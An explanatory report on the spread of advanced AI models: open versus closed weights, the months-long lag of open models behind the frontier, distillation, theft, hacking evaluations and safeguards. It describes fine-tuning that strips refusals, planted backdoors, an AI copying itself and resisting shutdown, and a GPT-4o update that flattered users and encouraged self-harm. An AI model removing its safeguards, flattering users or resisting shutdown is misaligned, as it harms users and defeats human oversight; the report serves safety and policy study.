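# The spread of advanced AI to the public and when its hazards become uncontrollable

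## What does it mean for AI to spread to the public, and for its hazards to become uncontrollable?

Advanced AI spreads to the public when an ability that only a few developers have at first becomes available to many more people, including businesses, hospitals, governments, hobbyists and criminals. The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier, and a small number of companies build them. Abilities spread beyond the frontier as developers sell access to their models, some developers publish models for anyone to download, rivals catch up or copy, and the price of running a given level of ability falls. Diffusion is the growth in the number of people and organisations able to use a given ability. Lag is the time between an ability's first appearance in a model that its developer keeps private and its first appearance in one that anyone can download. The lag is now only a few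 months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Most of the spread of advanced AI to the public is ordinary commerce. It raises safety concerns because some AI abilities help attackers as well as their targets, and because some of the ways AI spreads can't be reversed.

### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code for running it. The weights set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next, so they largely determine the output for a given input. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs improve. Training is expensive, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,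 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. GLM-5.3 Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in 2026, has 320 billion of these learned numbers, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes. That fits on a portable hard drive but is far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in working memory, so most people who want to run such a model rent a server.

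The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users reach the model through a website, an app, or an API, which is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through a service the developer controls, so the developer can screen the request, log it, close the sender's account, or replace the model overnight. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run it on a machine of their choosing without the developer's involvement.

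People often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates how much the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with everything outsiders need to study, change and redistribute it. Most published AI models come without their training data and training code, so outsiders can use them but not rebuild them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that the history of a model's development can also stay opaque. Some developers attach licence conditions, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that these offer weak protection. The licence on Meta's models explicitly prohibited military uses, yet the models allegedly ended up serving Chinese military purposes. The weights matter most for hazards, because people can use a model, for good or ill, without the data it was trained on.

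### The steps between closed and open

Developers can choose levels of access between fully open and fully closed. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between the two a false dichotomy. They drew on a scale that Irene Solaiman had proposed earlier that year in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues add a level at which customers can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer might use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting, or to a minority language barely covered in the original training data.

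| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Decide everything about the model's use |
| Staged access | Selected testers or partners use the model ahead of others | Choose the participants, widen the circle or stop |
| Hosted service | Customers send requests through an app or an API | Screen requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
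| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers retrain a version that stays on the developer's servers | Inspect the training material, screen requests, withdraw the version |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone runs, alters and passes on the model | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |
| Fully open data and code | Anyone runs and alters the model, studies how it came about, and can try to rebuild it | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |

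A developer loses much of its control over a model when people can download it. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls arrangements that stop short of this "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer offers a capability through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules on use, monitor for abuse and revoke access. A hosted model is not necessarily safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers have brought out harmful behaviour through hosted fine-tuning services. But a developer that learns of the problem can close the service.

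Staged access can also come before publication. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, then published them. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict access to their models with the strongest hacking skills, and require organisations to register before using them.

### Availability and adoption

Availability means who could use a capability, and adoption means who does. Availability is harder to count. For hosted AI services, a rough ceiling is the number of people online, which ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates at 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of the world's population. True availability is lower because the best models cost money and developers restrict some of them to approved customers.

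Adoption is much lower still. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to RYT9's Thai news report *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). The company bases the estimate on usage data from its own software, adjusted for differences in device markets, internet access and population. Microsoft acknowledges in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* that the measure is imperfect.

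Neither the number of users nor the number of people with access measures danger directly. One competent criminal group with the right model could add more danger than hundreds of millions of people asking a chatbot for recipes, who add very little. For misuse, access is usually a better indicator of risk than use, especially access by the small number of people who would do serious harm if they could.

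### Misuse, safeguards and the balance between attack and defence

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as running a fraud, writing malicious software or seeking help with a biological weapon. The system makes the harm cheaper or faster to carry out, or makes it possible for someone who lacked the skill.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts for patterns of abuse, and bans. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals.

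The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If three free models already write persuasive scam emails, a fourth adds almost no risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness of this measure, which is that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. For example, finding a flaw in a program can help its owner repair it or an intruder break in. Which side gains more depends on who looks first, how quickly a repair reaches the machines that need it, and how many machines never receive it.

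### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

Discussions of the spread of AI use the word "uncontrollable" for four different conditions. These conditions call for different remedies, and one can hold without another.

The simplest reason a public model's hazards become uncontrollable is that nobody can recall a published copy. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that went on to draw more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a correction but could not have made anyone install it. Hosting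 sites can delete a model, which obstructs casual users, but copies on private machines survive and their owners can post them elsewhere.

A second condition is that too many actors can supply a capability for anyone to deny access to it. This can happen even if no weights are published. If five companies sell the same skill through closed services, a customer banned by one can try the other four. A substitute is any other route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or one's own training run, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes substitutes cheaper to produce. In June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could match closed models such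 as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. Once a substitute that good exists, a company that withholds its own model keeps the skill from far fewer people.

Hazards can also become uncontrollable when defences fail to limit the damage. In this sense, the number of people with access matters only because of the damage they can do. Software repairs, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and well-rehearsed emergency procedures all limit what an attacker can achieve with a given tool, but they take time to build. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If the buffer is too short to build adequate defences, or if none are possible, the harm cannot be contained.

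The remaining condition is loss of control over an AI system itself. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Unlike misuse, where a person directs the model, the danger here comes from what the system does without or against human instructions. Loss of control could happen with a closed model that the public had never used. Publication matters for a different reason, which is that it lets more people run and modify a system that its developer can no longer repair or switch off.

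An AI model can be impossible to recall while its hazards remain manageable in every other respect. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, then changes its mind within hours and persuades the hosting sites to delete it. A few hundred people already have the file, and nobody can get it back from them. But if they keep it to themselves and no other developer has a model as good, most would-be attackers still cannot obtain the skill. If the maintainers of widely used software also received the model two months before publication and repaired the flaws it found, an intruder who runs one of those copies will mostly find flaws that have already been fixed. The model also runs only when somebody starts it, and stops when that person ends the program.

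Small changes would upset this situation. If one holder reposts the file, or one rival trains an equally capable model, access becomes very hard to deny. If the flaws are in industrial equipment that its owners never update, the maintainers' head start helps little and the harm may spread past containment. Loss of control would require something different, such as a version of the model that copies itself onto the machines it breaks into and keeps running after its operator tries to stop it.

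According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, supporters of open release argue that it prevents a mass concentration of power and treats AI as a public good. Critics argue that published models are easier to misuse than closed ones, and that developers cannot revoke access to downloaded copies.

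## How fast does an AI capability spread after it first appears?

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about two to ten months, depending on what researchers test and how they count. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so a capability would spread eventually even if nobody shared anything. Latecomers can catch up sooner by downloading a published model, copying the methods behind a closed one, training on its answers, or stealing it.

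### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of falling costs with a short equation. A developer invests *i* dollars in computation for a training run. Hardware prices determine how many arithmetic operations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Substituting one into the other gives:

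*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something people can do with the model, such as repairing a program. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

Both functions improve over time, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each operation. As a result, the investment needed to reach a fixed performance *p* falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance that a fixed investment *i* buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. The same improvements cause both effects, so cheaper training helps latecomers and leaders at once.

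Pilz and colleagues consider three actors whose spending stays constant over time: a company at the frontier, a smaller firm, and an individual or small research group. All three pay the same hardware prices and know the same algorithms, so at any given date the biggest spender has the best model. The frontier company therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by the smaller firm and then the individual or small group. By then the frontier company may have found capabilities that the others can't yet reach. The same is true of harmful capabilities, so the largest developers will usually encounter a danger before anyone else does.

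There are exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Specialised biological tools like it could help someone design a weapon. A large developer can also train a dangerous capability into a model without noticing, and outsiders may discover it first.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost falls threefold each year. Training it would cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, and about $0.4 million after five. An actor with a budget of *B* dollars could afford it after log(100 million ÷ *B*) ÷ log(3) years, which is about two years for a firm with $10 million and a little over four for a group with $1 million. After five years, the original developer, still spending $100 million, could train a model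 that would have cost $24 billion at the starting prices.

The threefold rate is illustrative, but it is close to what researchers have measured. In the most recent case that Pilz and colleagues give, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what that model had cost two years before, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. The cost of training a program to sort images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. Training methods have changed a good deal since then, and the present rate could be well above or below these.

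The assumption of constant budgets is false for the leading developers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Bigger budgets move the frontier further ahead of everyone else, but they don't slow the fall in the price of existing capabilities. Secrecy does slow that fall, because latecomers can't use algorithms they don't know about. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

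A leader's advantage also shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra investment in that task brings almost no improvement and everyone else can catch up. If a dangerous capability had a ceiling, defenders could no longer count on having a better model than their attackers.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

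Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how fast the most advanced AI is progressing has a frontier target. It can focus on the few organisations with the largest computing clusters, which remain few and conspicuous as frontier training gets more expensive. Preventing novices from getting help with smallpox or an attack on the power grid is a fixed-capability target. The level of ability that worries the government stays the same, but reaching it gets cheaper, so there are more people to watch.

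Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, controls on chip exports can plausibly limit how many developers assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

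One objection is that the frontier matters for misuse too, since defenders with the newest model can counter attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this for some cases and considers it part of using the adaptation buffer well. This kind of defense probably works better for software than for biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

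Toner leaves loss of control out of this argument, and it is less clear whether the same distinction applies there. If only the most advanced systems could ever escape human control, monitoring the frontier would be enough. But systems may become hard to control at a fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that falling costs would then allow more people to build such systems, even if every leading developer recognised the danger and held back.

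### Shortcuts past the cost of training

Falling costs alone look too slow to explain how closely open-weight models follow the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If costs fell threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the budget would take about two years to match a frontier model, but Z.ai's models have trailed the frontier by only months. The comparison is rough because companies also pay for computing to run experiments and serve customers, not just to train models.

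Publishing a model speeds up access for ordinary users more than anything else. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it, so access no longer spreads in order of budget. The smaller firm and the individual in the three-actor example get the capability on the same day.

Rival developers can also copy ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to work through problems in long chains of reasoning, several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computation. Developers have more reason to try something once they know it is possible. They must still pay for a training run and wait perhaps three months, though, and the leaders can copy their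 rivals' ideas too, especially from open models.

### Distillation and the US accusations

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, and on the stronger model's reasoning if that is visible.

Epoch AI's evidence on how much computation distillation saves is patchy, as the author acknowledges. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the savings ranged from several-fold on a set of graduate-level science questions to over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. This wide range suggests that narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. Epoch AI's best guess is that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, but probably less than tenfold.

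Smaller student models retain less of R1's ability. R1 answered 71.5 per cent of the science questions correctly, a student with 32 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights) answered 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8 per cent. Distillation doesn't need much text, however, and about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) are enough to distil R1.

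The US government regards distillation as the main way Chinese developers keep up. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused entities in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the resulting abilities might not last, as American companies get better at detecting distillation. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large volumes of data out of OpenAI's service.

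Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the accusation in more detail in a joint advisory on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the scale and the methods, which included proxy services that hide a customer's location, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

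China rejected the claims the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had already interpreted the April memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

On the American side, the researcher Nathan Lambert also disagrees, arguing in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation is not the major factor. Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 entirely to more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments and learns from success and failure. A developer can't get those environments, or the systems for running them, by distilling a rival's answers. Lambert adds that Chinese developers now buy environments from some of the same American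 data companies that supply the leading US developers. He is also puzzled that US companies have been slow to fix known ways of extracting their models' reasoning.

The volume the agencies allege would be enough to matter, given how few tokens it took to distil R1, but it doesn't show how much ability the companies gained. If distillation is the core of their strategy, US developers could lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models from the public. If Epoch AI and Lambert are closer to the truth, these measures would make the Chinese companies somewhat less efficient but wouldn't stop them from competing.

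### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything that a published model would provide, without needing to train a model. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to attempt such thefts. None had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but there are documented cases of people stealing the knowledge behind models, which lowers the cost of training a new one. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

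### What it costs to run a downloaded model

Anyone who downloads a large model still needs the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another leading open model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, they need about 750 gigabytes and 2.8 terabytes of working memory. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran GLM-5.2 in one-byte form on rented data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 750-gigabyte model needs at least six of them.

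Most individuals can't afford to buy that hardware, but they can afford to rent it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 carried out one demanding hacking job from start to finish with about $1,000 of computing. Less ambitious work costs much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, compared the cost of long simulated attacks in which each model processed 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

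On shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so a user's costs could differ.

At these prices, cost does little to prevent a single attack but is a more serious barrier to thousands. A cloud provider might also notice what a customer is doing with rented computers.

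The hardware needed for a given capability tends to shrink as well. GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3 on many tests with little more than a quarter as many parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The leading open models in late 2026 are far too big for such a chip, so someone with only a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model to match them.

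### The measured lag in hacking skills

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for a dangerous skill. It puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed models in cyber capability. AISI's earlier, unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

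The lower end of the July range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners, and 8 required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro performed comparably to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

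AISI also tested the models in simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

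AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects more generally that open models often look strong on tests but lack some of the best closed models' ability to generalise. Anthropic competes with the open developers, but the pattern in AISI's data is consistent with his view.

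The simulated networks had no defenders at work and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded target. The tests probably also understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, and a determined attacker would. AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a partial answer. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and on three new simulated networks the model performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the skill available to everyone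 had risen.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This agrees closely with AISI's finding. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but the results varied greatly by subject. On a school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 scored 97.1. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, they scored 21.4 and 38.1 respectively. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, and press reports in June had described rough parity with Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

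### The lag in general ability

Broader comparisons combine many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model, rather than be statistically hard to tell apart from it.

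Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, 8 of them private, and found that the gap was about twice as long on the private tests.

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is dated 3 December. It measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same composite score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model, so it is lowest on release day. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

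Other researchers have measured narrower skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The Decoder reports a similar estimate by Lyptus Research for hacking tasks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give one based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview on that index, while Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as similarly able to build complete attacks.

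| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter criterion |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
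| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking task completed | About 5.7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months, with few tests behind some scores |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

These figures show no steady trend. AISI's gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability rose from three months over 2023 to 2025 to four in early 2026. SemiAnalysis describes open models nearly catching up with one generation of closed models just as the next one moves ahead. Llama 2 was far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, but OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model shortly before.

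Extrapolation has predicted this poorly. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking gap between open-source and frontier models until it reached zero on the date in the title. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

Even with a five-month lag, many attackers wait less than five months for a capability. Some can misuse a closed model through its ordinary service if they find a way around the safeguards. Others can use an open model's hosted version before its weights come out, as customers of Kimi K3.1 Pro could in October. A state with enough computing power can train its own model and may not need to wait for anyone else to publish one. The lag also applies only to frontier ability, and many attacks need much less ability than that.

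Other attackers will wait longer. A matching average score doesn't guarantee that an open model can carry out a particular attack, as GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests. A group that downloads the weights has to rent machines, remove the refusals, connect the model to hacking tools and learn to use it well. The group also needs a target it can reach.

Comparing release dates also makes open developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert thinks Z.ai publishes models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic typically spend months on testing and preparation. The comparison leaves out those months, which help people preparing defences only if the developer shares what it has found.

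Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and starts selling access in April, and a comparable open model appears in September. Measured by release dates, the open model lags by five months. A gang that needs the open model and takes six weeks to set it up can begin in mid-October, more than nine months after the capability first existed, but a gang that gets past the safeguards on the company's hosted model can begin in April. If the victims run old software with well-known flaws, a model from the previous year might have been enough for the attack.

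## Can a published model be recalled or kept safe?

Nobody can recall a published model, and someone with enough data and patience can undo any safeguard developers have so far built into one. Some safeguards still make misuse considerably harder, and they seem to work better against misuse in specialised biology than against hacking.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can monitor use, ban users, repair the model or withdraw it only while requests pass through its own servers. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because people then run copies on machines it doesn't know about. They can also leave off any filters that came with the weights.

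The developer also loses track of modified versions of the model. People retrain it, merge it with other models and repost the result, often from another country. Casper and colleagues point out that any of these people can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. It is then hard to work out who is responsible. If the original developer publishes a correction for a fault, the altered versions keep the fault until their own makers fix it.

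Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the American company's decision to publish its Inkling models in 2026, concedes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A would-be criminal can therefore download an already altered model.

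It's hard to infer much about harm from these counts, because many people who want a model without refusals are probably writing fiction or are tired of chatbots that refuse harmless questions. The evidence of harm is clearer for images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Permanent access helps researchers too. Thinking Machines notes that they learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study published weights directly.

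### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing only the published version of a model understates the risk if attackers can retrain it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

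They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its scores on general tests. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

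The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss without a browser.

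The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code, but an intruder on a live system would risk detection. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. gpt-oss tended to fail for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches.

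OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish. They judged the marginal risk to be small, though they too warned that such risks can add up.

This test was more demanding than those most open developers report, and the conclusion seems reasonable for that model. But it depended on gpt-oss being too weak to do much harm and on similar models already being available. A more capable model could fail the same test, and OpenAI had no safeguard that would have held in that case. Within a year, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on a simulated corporate network. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged itself by its own framework without outside oversight,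 and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

Thinking Machines repeated the exercise for Inkling. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and had four outside organisations test the original model for risks. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open models, but expects this to change as its models approach the frontier.

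### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safety training usually makes only a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a little more training can undo it. Filtering the training data avoids this problem by removing dangerous material before the model can learn from it. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

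The filter had up to two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that another AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of documents passed this stage and were kept. A small language model could then read the rest and discard only those it judged dangerous, which took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. A gentler version used the second stage only in the final phase, where it discarded 5 per cent of documents.

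To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less hazardous topics. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

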